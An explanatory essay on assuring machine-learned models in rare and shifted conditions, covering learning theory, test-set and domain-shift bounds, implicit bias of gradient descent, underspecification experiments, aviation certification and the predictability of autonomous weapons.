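# Assuring how learned models behave in rare and unfamiliar conditions, from civil systems to autonomous weapons

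## What has to be assured, and how learned models are made

Assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For most of the field's history, engineers have assured machines and programs that people designed part by part. To make a learned model, developers instead choose a general form of function and a training procedure, which sets the function's numerical parameters from examples. Such models identify military vehicles, obstacles for cars and runways for aircraft in camera images. They often do well on average but can still fail badly on inputs that were rare or absent in their training data.

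*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) measures how camouflage affects the recognition of military vehicles. It tests a detector, a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its type. The detector was trained on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. On new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, it scored 86.6 out of 100 on mean average precision, which combines naming the vehicle correctly with placing the box accurately. On vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, the score fell to 56.8. It was lowest for foliage (54.1) and highest for multi-spectral covers (75.4), which alter the surface but leave the outline largely intact. Most of the vehicles stood close to the camera in plain view, so they were easy to find, but it was hard to tell one tracked vehicle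 with a turret from another.

Camouflage is one condition that degrades vision models in the field. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) adds bad weather, smoke and partly hidden objects. A vehicle type missing from the training data is a harder problem, because the detector has no label for it. At best the detector reports nothing, and at worst it misreports the vehicle as one of the fifteen types it has labels for.

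### Training and testing

Write $x$ for an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and $y$ for the correct answer. A model is a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters, often many millions of numbers. A loss function $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ scores each answer: close to zero for a good one, larger for a worse one. Developers would like to make the expected loss small:

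$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

This is the average over everything that the process behind the data could produce, with each case weighted by its probability. Those probabilities, $P$, are the training distribution. Nobody knows $P$ itself. Developers have only $n$ examples from it, so they minimise the average loss over those:

$$\hat{R}_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

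Minimising this average in place of the expected loss is called empirical risk minimisation ("risk" is the statisticians' word for expected loss). Each example has weight $1/n$. Unless the developers change the loss function, mistaking an ambulance for a tank adds as much to the loss as mistaking one type of tank for another. A condition with no examples adds nothing to the average, so the error there can be high even when the average is low.

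The usual way to bring the sum down is stochastic gradient descent. One step goes as follows. The training program picks a small random batch $B_t$ of examples, runs the model on them and computes the loss. It then computes the gradient of that loss, which is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i)$$

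The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, often with refinements to the basic rule, without anyone writing down what a T-90 tank looks like. Stein and colleagues ran about 64,800 iterations for each detector, starting from a model that others had already trained on large general image collections.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates the result with a curve through eleven points, each taken from a parabola with a little measurement error. The curve follows the parabola where the points are close together but drifts away from it across a wide gap between two points. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could swing wildly in the gap without any penalty in training. The curve still has a value at every position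 in the gap, but it is impossible to tell from the value alone that it is a guess.

Since theory seldom predicts how well a given model will do, developers measure it. Before training, they set aside part of the data, called the held-out test set, and afterwards they compute the model's average loss or accuracy on it. If the test examples are independent draws from $P$, this average is a fair estimate of the expected loss or accuracy under $P$. It estimates performance in use only if the inputs in use also come from $P$.

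The vehicle experiment shows how much that assumption can matter. Stein and colleagues trained further detectors on a mixture of real images and synthetic ones, which made up a quarter of the total and were produced by an image-editing model that added camouflage to the training photographs. The best of these detectors scored 69.9 on real camouflaged vehicles, 13.1 points above the original detector. On uncamouflaged vehicles it scored 87.7 against the original's 86.6, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated training runs. A developer with only the ordinary test set would have had no good reason to prefer either detector.

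### Rare inputs, distribution shift and opponents

A model can meet trouble outside its familiar inputs in several ways, and they call for different evidence.

A rare input is one that can occur under the training distribution, but with very low probability. If one image in 10,000 shows a vehicle half buried in a snowdrift, a random sample of 360 images has about a 96% chance of containing none. Collecting more data in the same way would eventually turn some up, though it may be slow and expensive.

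Under distribution shift, the inputs in use, or their correct answers, follow a different distribution from those in training. More data from the old distribution does not cure this. Statisticians separate several kinds of shift:

- In covariate shift the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Camouflage is an example: a T-90 under netting is still a T-90.
- In label shift the mix of answers changes, as when a vehicle type that was scarce in the training photographs makes up most of the traffic on a particular front.
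- In concept shift the same input comes to need a different answer. If an army captures a vehicle and drives it away, an identical picture now shows a friend instead of an enemy.

Shift often introduces out-of-sample conditions, which are conditions the training data did not cover. A held-out photograph of an uncamouflaged T-90 is not out-of-sample in this sense, even though the model was not trained on it, because the training data included many similar photographs.

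Matters change again when an opponent chooses the inputs. An average over any fixed distribution is then the wrong quantity. If $A(x)$ is the set of alterations that the opponent is able to make to a scene $x$, the relevant number is the worst case:

$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

An arrangement of paint and branches that would occur by chance once in a billion scenes can appear every day once somebody discovers that it fools the model. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, therefore treats safety against adversaries as a separate notion. It also criticises much research on attacks against vision systems for defining $A(x)$ too narrowly, as small numerical changes to pixels. Practical disturbances come from rain, fog and what people do to the scene.

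Camouflage has features of both shift and attack. The people who covered the vehicles in the photographs from TNO, the Dutch research organisation where most of the team works, meant to hide them, but nobody designed the covers to defeat this detector. The fall in score from 86.6 to 56.8 is therefore best read as a measurement of shift. An opponent who could test covers against the detector might well push the score lower.

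### What assurance asks for

A test score measures past performance on particular data. Assurance needs a claim about future behaviour, the conditions under which the claim holds, evidence for it, and a probability of failure that the people responsible will tolerate. Engineers call a structured argument that connects these an assurance case.

One worked example in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. The claim might be that, in daylight, above a minimum visibility and on paved runways of given widths, the system never reports the runway more than a certain distance from its true position. Such a list of conditions, including place, weather, speed and task, is called the operational design domain. It matters more for a learned model than for an ordinary program because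 it also determines what the developers' data must cover. EASA makes it central to "learning assurance", its version for learned systems of the checks on ordinary software development. EASA has given developers no further guidance on how to write the domain down, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) offers a tabular notation for doing so.

A failure probability means little without a unit, such as an image, a use, an hour or a mile. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is 95% accurate on each image and uses up to 30 images per item. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on an item with 30 images is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 78.5%, so a model that performs respectably on single images is close to useless for whole items.

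Civil aviation has the best-known target. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failures by their effects and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each grade. The limit is on the order of one in 100,000 for major failures, one in ten million for hazardous failures, and one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) for catastrophic failures, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so observing such a rate directly would take an enormous number of tests.

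The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde. British regulators wanted the probability of all catastrophic system failures together to stay below $10^{-7}$ per hour. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in no more than a hundred ways and gave each an equal share. One in a billion per hour is therefore the allowance for a single type of failure, and the FAA states that it is not an accident-rate goal. Even when a design meets this figure, no single component failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and a favourable calculation does not count if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

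A classifier that is right 99% of the time and handles one image a second makes about 36 errors an hour. A single error is unlikely to cause an accident in a well-designed system, which compares successive images and data from other sensors before it acts. Someone still has to show that these checks prevent enough of the errors from causing accidents, and that a condition such as fog does not make all the checks fail together.

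Regulators have also never relied on counting failures to approve complicated software. The billion-hour figure applies to hazards whose rates engineers can estimate, such as worn or broken components. The FAA accepts that testing a complex system exhaustively for design mistakes may be impossible or impractical, and it lets manufacturers use "development assurance" instead, a disciplined process whose rigour increases with the harm a malfunction could do. The current industry standard for airborne software is DO-178C.

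That process centres on traceability. A requirement might be that a warning sounds when the wing's angle to the airflow passes a limit. An engineer can trace that requirement to the lines of code that compare the angle with the limit and to the tests that exercise those lines, and can trace any line back to the requirement that justifies it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software acted on readings from a faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified.

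A learned model breaks the chain in the middle. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the training process and the weights (the model's parameters) take the place of source code, and no requirements document specifies either. An inspector cannot find the lines of code that implement "recognise a T-90 under netting". A typical image classifier has fixed parameters once in service and gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the paper overstates the case when it treats neural networks as non-deterministic by design. Tests are easy to repeat, but a pass on one image is not firm evidence that the model will pass on a slightly different one.

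*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) concludes that requirements-based certification does not suit data-driven development, so other evidence is needed. EASA wants developers to show that their data are complete and representative, that the model is robust, and that it has no unintended behaviour. No single technique provides all of this evidence. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods in which mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and restrictions on system design each met only some of the objectives.

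### Autonomous weapons, reliability and predictability

The problem is hardest for weapons, because the conditions of war are difficult to reproduce in tests and an enemy works to make them harder to reproduce. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the US Department of Defense directive of 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised when it appeared. The department updated the directive in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. International bodies have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

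The International Committee of the Red Cross, in ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), uses a similar definition and draws out its main consequence: the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The ICRC also separates two properties that are easy to run together. Reliability is how often a system does what it should. Predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in given conditions. (The rules on weapons give the word further, legal meanings.)

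Either property can exist without the other. A detector that always fails on vehicles under netting is unreliable there, but a commander who knows this can avoid using it on them. A detector that works 99 times in 100, but whose failures nobody can foresee, is reliable and hard to predict. In a small example using real footage, Alblas and colleagues ran a general-purpose image model, without special training on military vehicles, on frames from three videos from Ukraine. It named the type of vehicle correctly in 81%, 45% and 88% of cases, and they attributed the differences to video quality. The unweighted mean, 71%, doesn't match the model's accuracy on any of the three videos and would be a poor estimate of its accuracy on a fourth.

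The ICRC further divides predictability into a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome. Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because events around it trigger the attack. Militaries have limited this unpredictability by restricting the weapons' tasks and where and when they operate. Most of the autonomous weapons that the ICRC surveyed protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, and they generally run on simple, hand-written rules. Some loitering weapons, which circle an area before they attack, home in on radars that match a stored radio signature. Users can look up that signature, whereas the parameters of a trained image detector contain no comparable list of what will trigger it.

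## Why low average error does not bound error on rare inputs

An error rate is an average, so a model can fail on every member of a rare group of inputs while its error rate barely moves. Let $A$ be such a group, for instance all scenes with a vehicle half buried in snow, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that an input from the training distribution falls in $A$. Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, which makes the expected loss $R$ equal to the error rate. If $R_A$ is the error rate on $A$ and $R_{\text{rest}}$ the error rate on everything else, then

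$$R = \varepsilon R_A + (1-\varepsilon) R_{\text{rest}} \;\ge\; \varepsilon R_A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_A \le \frac{R}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a model has a total error of 0.1% and a group makes up one input in 10,000, the bound on the group's error rate $R_A$ is $0.001/0.0001 = 10$, or 1,000%. This bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. For a group that makes up 1% of inputs, the bound is 10%, which is useful. A model with a total error of 0.1% can fail on every input from any group rarer than one in a thousand.

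No calculation can tighten this bound without more information, because all of a model's errors could lie in $A$. A lower average error does not necessarily mean a lower error on $A$. A model that fails on every input in $A$ and nowhere else has a total error of 0.01%, a tenth of the first model's.

Training to minimise expected loss also gives rare events little weight. In *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) study mobile phone networks that must keep working through natural disasters and other extreme events. They prove that an event's contribution to the expected loss shrinks in proportion to its probability, and conclude that a system designed to minimise expected loss will not prepare specifically for extremely rare events, whatever the loss function.

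That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the proof holds the loss fixed while the probability shrinks, but a developer who knows about an event can give it a larger loss to compensate. The paper argues in response that nobody can compute such probabilities, and that the worst events are the ones nobody has thought of. Second, $A$ still counts toward the expected loss. If a model could set its answers on $A$ independently of its answers elsewhere, minimizing the expected loss would require the right answers on $A$, however rare $A$ was. The errors on $A$ come from limits on examples, training time and the flexibility of the model.

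The limit on examples is severe. If a condition turns up once in ten million inputs, the chance that a million independent examples all miss it is

$$(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

About nine in ten training sets of that size therefore contain no instance of the condition. Developers would need about 30 million examples for a 95% chance of getting at least one. Ordinary conditions can combine to produce one this rare. If snow, netting and a low sun each occur independently in one scene in 200, all three occur together in one scene in eight million.

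### What a large test set bounds

Developers usually answer worries about a model with a bigger test set. For the average, this works very well. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average of independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. If $\hat{R}_n$ is the error rate on $n$ test examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

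$$R \le \hat{R}_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million test examples and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the square root is 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points. The inequality applies to any model, however large or opaque, but it requires independent examples from the distribution in question, and developers must not have used the test set to choose or adjust the model. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urges researchers to routinely report a test-set bound with their results.

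An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives an even tighter bound when errors are few. For a model that makes 1,000 errors in a million tests, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate below 0.22%, and the exact calculation puts it below about 0.105%. But $R$ is an average over the whole distribution, so even a tight bound on $R$ must be divided by $\varepsilon$ to bound the error on $A$.

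Suppose again that $A$ makes up one input in 10,000. A test set of a million examples will contain about 100 members of $A$. If the model gets all of them wrong, its measured error rises by 0.01 percentage points, a twelfth of the Hoeffding margin. Anyone who scored those 100 examples separately would notice the failure. But the margin for a set of 100 is 12 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.12 would take a million examples from $A$, or ten billion in all if they came from ordinary sampling. The test set would most likely contain no examples of the one-in-ten-million condition. Scoring $A$ separately also requires someone to have thought of it, and there are far more possible combinations of weather, terrain, damage and lighting than anyone could list.

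Statistical learning theory also has bounds that don't require a test set. They add to the training error an allowance for how many different models the training procedure could have produced. These bounds are usually much looser than those from a test set, and they too bound only the average error.

### When the conditions of use differ

All of this assumed that the inputs in use come from the training distribution $P$. Suppose that they come from another distribution, $Q$, while the right answer to any given input stays the same (covariate shift). If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probability densities of an input $x$ under the two distributions, then the error in use is

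$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

The expected error in use is the training-distribution error with each input weighted by the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which is how many times more common the input is in use than in training. If snow scenes make up one in 10,000 inputs in training and one in ten on a winter front, their ratio is 1,000. A model that has a total error of 0.1% on the training distribution but fails on every snow scene would have an error of about 10% on that front.

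Where the training density $p(x)$ is zero, the ratio is unbounded. There is no training error at such inputs to reweight, so the error on them can be anything from 0 to 100%. Reweighting therefore works only if every input that can occur in use is also possible in training, and if the same rule determines the correct answers in both. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, makes the shared rule part of the definition of the standard problem of correcting a biased sample. Camouflage that never appears in the training distribution violates the first condition, and a captured vehicle violates the second because it looks the same but has changed sides.

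Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive a bound that needs neither condition. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then has to work for a new user, whose mail is different. Let $H$ be the class of classifiers from which training chooses, and take $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

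$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}(P,Q) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda.$$

The terms are as follows:

- $R_P(h)$ is the error under the training distribution.
- $\hat{d}(P,Q)$ is the measured divergence between the two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers in $H$ and compare how often they disagree with each other on inputs from training and on inputs from use. The divergence is twice the largest such difference, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. Estimating it requires no correct answers, only inputs.
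- The square root is an allowance for estimating the divergence from samples. The number $v$, the VC dimension of $H$, measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of points that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error, under $P$ and $Q$ added together, that any single classifier in $H$ could achieve.

The last term, $\lambda$, is large when no classifier in the class does well in both the training conditions and the new ones. In that case, good performance in training is no reason to expect good performance in use. If $\lambda$ is small, some classifier does well in both, and the other terms limit how much worse the trained classifier can be. Measuring $\lambda$ requires correct answers for inputs from the new conditions, so people who lack those answers, and therefore most need the bound, have to assume a value for $\lambda$.

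The bound is also too loose to be useful for deep networks. With a million inputs from each distribution, the square-root term is 0.22 for a modest VC dimension of 100 and above 20 for a VC dimension of a million. A very flexible class will also usually contain two classifiers that agree on familiar inputs and disagree on most of the new ones, and one such pair brings half the divergence close to 1. The bound then exceeds 100% even for a network that would do well. And since $R_Q$ is an average over the new conditions, it can still be low when error on a rare group within them is high.

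### What gradient descent adds

Rare examples also have little influence during training. With batches of 256, a condition that makes up one example in 10,000 appears in about one batch in 40, where it usually supplies just one of the 256 averaged gradients.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show the consequence in a deliberately oversimplified problem. Each class $k$ of examples has a parameter $w_k$ of its own, whose ideal value is zero, and contributes a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}w_k^2$, weighted by the class's frequency $\pi_k$. The gradient for $w_k$ is then proportional to $\pi_k$, and after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$

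$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}.$$

A larger learning rate would speed up learning on the rare classes, but above a certain point it makes learning on the most common class unstable. If the most common class makes up half the examples, a learning rate of 2 removes its error in a single step. At the same learning rate, a class that makes up one in 10,000 examples still has half its original error after about 3,500 steps.

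They found the same pattern in real networks. In one experiment, they took a standard set of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images of each digit, and added some 10,000 new classes with five images each, so that the rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes. It used the whole data set at every step, so unlucky batches cannot explain this. Adam, a variant that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients, made progress on both halves. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, prove a version of the result for a simple model that predicts the next word from the current one. When word frequencies fall off as they do in ordinary text, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size.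 For a simplified stand-in for Adam, it grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size.

Kunstner and colleagues note, however, that gradient descent fits rare classes as fast as common ones when the examples have almost nothing in common with one another. Giving rare classes extra weight can also help gradient descent fit them, although it changes what the training minimises. All these results concern rare examples that are in the training set, and no choice of optimiser makes up for missing examples.

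Many different functions fit the same training data equally well, so a model's behavior in conditions missing from that data depends on which function training arrives at. For example, consider a classifier that has to tell tanks from trucks using two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is $+1$ if the vehicle has a turret and $-1$ if not. The second, $x_2$, is $+3$ if the ground is mud and $-3$ if it is a paved road. In the training data, every tank stands in mud and every truck stands on a road, so the only inputs are $(1, 3)$ for tanks and $(-1, -3)$ for trucks. A positive score means "tank".

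| Score | Tank in mud $(1,3)$ | Truck on road $(-1,-3)$ | Tank on road $(1,-3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only: $x_1$ | 1 (tank) | −1 (truck) | 1 (tank) |
| Ground only: $x_2$ | 3 (tank) | −3 (truck) | −3 (truck) |
| Gradient descent: $x_1 + 3x_2$ | 10 (tank) | −10 (truck) | −8 (truck) |

All three classifiers have zero training error and would have zero error on any test set from the same source, but they classify a tank on a road differently. Gradient descent produces the third row if the weights start at zero, because every step adds a multiple of $(1,3)$ to them and they keep that direction throughout training. By the time this model gives a tank in mud a 99.99% probability of being a tank, it gives the tank on the road a 99.94% probability of being a truck.

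This result depended on the scale the designer chose for the ground feature, not on any property of tanks or trucks. Had the designer recorded the ground as $\pm\tfrac{1}{3}$ instead of $\pm 3$, gradient descent would have produced a model that relied mostly on shape and gave the right answer.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general rule for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum $w\cdot x$. Suppose that some such classifier gets every training example right, and that the loss falls off exponentially for confident correct answers, as the usual logistic loss does. Write the labels as $y_i = \pm 1$. Then from any starting point, with a small enough learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

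$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\ln t$. The vector $\hat{w}$ defines the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The reason is that an example with a correct score of $s$ contributes roughly $e^{-s}$ to the gradient, so late in training almost all the push comes from the examples closest to the boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this with linear regression, where gradient descent has a similar preference for the solution with the smallest weights.

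The theorem also accounts for some of the overconfidence. The direction of the weight vector settles very slowly, but its length keeps growing. A longer vector makes every answer more confident, including the wrong ones. Soudry and colleagues observed this in a network trained on small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, its error on held-out photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its average loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

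Preferring a wide margin makes sense for inputs that resemble the training examples, but it can reduce accuracy on inputs that don't. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a harder version of the tank problem. One feature always gave the right answer. A second feature, the "shortcut", had a scale ten times larger and agreed with the right answer in 90% of training examples. Another 298 features were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy on them, but its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing, on new data in which the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. It had fewer parameters than examples, so having too many parameters does not explain the failure. The paper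 also proves that when the shortcut agrees with the right answer often enough and its scale is large enough, the maximum-margin solution depends on it more than on the reliable feature. It proposes altered loss functions that avoid the problem in this setting.

For deep networks the theory is much less complete. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) covers networks whose output varies smoothly with the parameters and grows by a fixed power when all the parameters grow together, a description many practical networks do not fit. If a network does fit it, comes to classify all its training examples correctly, and has parameters whose direction converges, then that direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A point can satisfy those conditions without being the true maximum. The kind of margin also depends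 on the optimiser, because gradient descent, Adam and the newer Muon each correspond to a different measure of parameter size and so favour different solutions.

Even a complete theory of which parameters training favors would not fully explain which function a network learns because, as Soudry and colleagues point out, it is generally unclear how a preference among parameters translates into a preference among functions. At present, nobody can derive from the data and the training procedure how a large network will classify a tank on a road. Researchers can, however, train several networks that score equally well and measure how much their outputs differ on unfamiliar inputs.

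### Whether failure is inevitable

Stadelmann and colleagues go much further and argue that confident error is inherent in statistical learning. In their view, a trained model gives the answer that its data make most likely and has no independent way to check whether that answer is true. They describe a test in which a language model was given an altered riddle. In the usual version, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he is my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The altered version states outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. The model still answered "mother", apparently because the familiar riddle is so much more common in its training data.

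The mechanism is real, and the tank example reproduces it in miniature. But the claim that a model will report any result with "optimistic confidence" goes too far. A classifier can give a low probability to its own best answer, and developers can adjust those probabilities to match observed accuracy or compare the answers of several models. Stadelmann and colleagues mention these methods and object that they are expensive and cannot eliminate the problem. If the standard is elimination, they are right. An assurance case needs something weaker, namely that confident errors are rare enough for a stated use, and whether a given method achieves this is an empirical matter. (Detecting unfamiliar inputs has limits of its own.)

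Their inspection example also needs correcting. They calculate that a model with a 5% error rate per image patch has a 78.5% chance of making at least one error on an item of 30 patches. This assumes that errors on different patches are independent, which they do not state and which is doubtful for patches of the same object under the same lamp. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 5%, if the errors always occur together, to 100%. Suppose one item in ten is badly lit and has a 41% error rate per patch, while the others have 1%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one error on an item drops to about 33%. Even the original figure would leave more than a fifth of items without an error, so it does not support their remark that one should expect a wrong result from every use.

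Dependence between errors can also increase the risk of failure. If a system looks at an object three times and takes the majority result, a 5% error rate per look falls to 0.7% when the errors are independent, but stays at 5% when they always occur together. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the failure rate when a single error is enough to cause failure, and underestimates it when the design relies on repeated checks. Safety arguments involve repeated checks much more often.

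Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they hold that human-level general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible. They start from ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, yet a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible histories is about 130 times the starting stake, while the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left.

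Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, so the distribution of data in use will always differ from the distribution in training. In that case, they write, a small training error "provides no guarantee as to future performance".

This is correct as a statement about guarantees, and it follows from the density ratio. The argument depends less on non-ergodicity than they suggest. The gamble is non-ergodic, but each round is a fair draw between the same two multipliers, so a model that had observed past rounds could predict the odds of the next one as well as anyone. (They do warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems.) The argument depends mainly on the change of distribution, which can happen with or without non-ergodicity.

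The step from "no guarantee" to "impossible" needs a further premise. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, so a changing distribution cannot by itself rule out good responses. Their further premise is that no mathematical model can capture how people do this. That may be true, but the equations of learning theory do not establish it. They also criticise widely used AI benchmarks because test questions have leaked into training data, but they concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove a lack of ability and that models keep improving on tests designed to prevent such leaks.

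The same gap appears in arguments from the "no free lunch" theorem, which Matthiesen and colleagues cite to show that a system optimal in normal conditions is unlikely to be optimal after a disruption. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible assignment of correct answers. Nearly all of those assignments are patternless, but the real world has patterns that persist when conditions change, such as a turret still being a turret on different ground.

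That regularity makes extrapolation possible. Matthiesen and colleagues state that knowledge carries over to new circumstances if some features keep the same relation to the outcome. Shape is such a feature in the tank example, so the shape-only classifier is right about every combination of vehicle and ground, including those absent from its training data. Matthiesen and colleagues also acknowledge that large language models handle unfamiliar inputs better than statistical learning theory can explain, though they expect the most extreme disruptions to require something more.

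Broad data can steer training towards such features. Adding a single tank on a road, $(1,-3)$, to the training set changes the maximum-margin solution from the direction $(1,3)$ to $(1,0)$, which gives the ground no weight. Gradient descent converges to the same solution however many such examples there are, but it takes longer when there are few. By a rough calculation, with one tank on a road among a million ordinary examples, plain gradient descent would need several million steps, each over the whole data set, to classify that tank correctly. If a tenth of the examples were tanks on roads, a few dozen steps would be enough.

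Real data are messier than two clean features. In the training set used by Puli and colleagues, about 100 of the 1,000 examples contradicted the shortcut, and the model memorised them instead of learning from them. Building broad training data also requires someone to anticipate the conditions it should cover. Stein and colleagues could add synthetic camouflage to their training images only because they knew what camouflage looks like.

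A developer who expects a model to extrapolate is therefore assuming that some feature keeps the same relationship to the correct output in the new conditions, and that the model relies on that feature. Low error on familiar data cannot confirm the second assumption, because the shape-only and ground-only classifiers both score perfectly there. Testing them on photographs of tanks on roads would reveal the difference.

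## Experiments with unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on full-sized networks. They train several models to the same test score, change the inputs in a chosen way and compare the results.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model. These copies shared their initial training on a far bigger image collection and differed only in the randomness of their final training on ImageNet.

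All the copies were then tested on versions of the test photographs distorted at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
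| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart. The ordinary test score did not predict which copy would do best on distorted images, since its correlation with the scores on those images was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

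Pixelation lowered every copy's score by far more (56 points on average) than the copies differed from one another. D'Amour and colleagues call those differences underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure leave open which of many equally good models will result. They contrast it with failures that the training data make likely. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training data, so any copy would tend to learn it, whatever its seed.

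Models with similar average scores can also make different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 had nearly equal overall scores on the ObjectNet photographs, but they typically gave different answers on 51% of them, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

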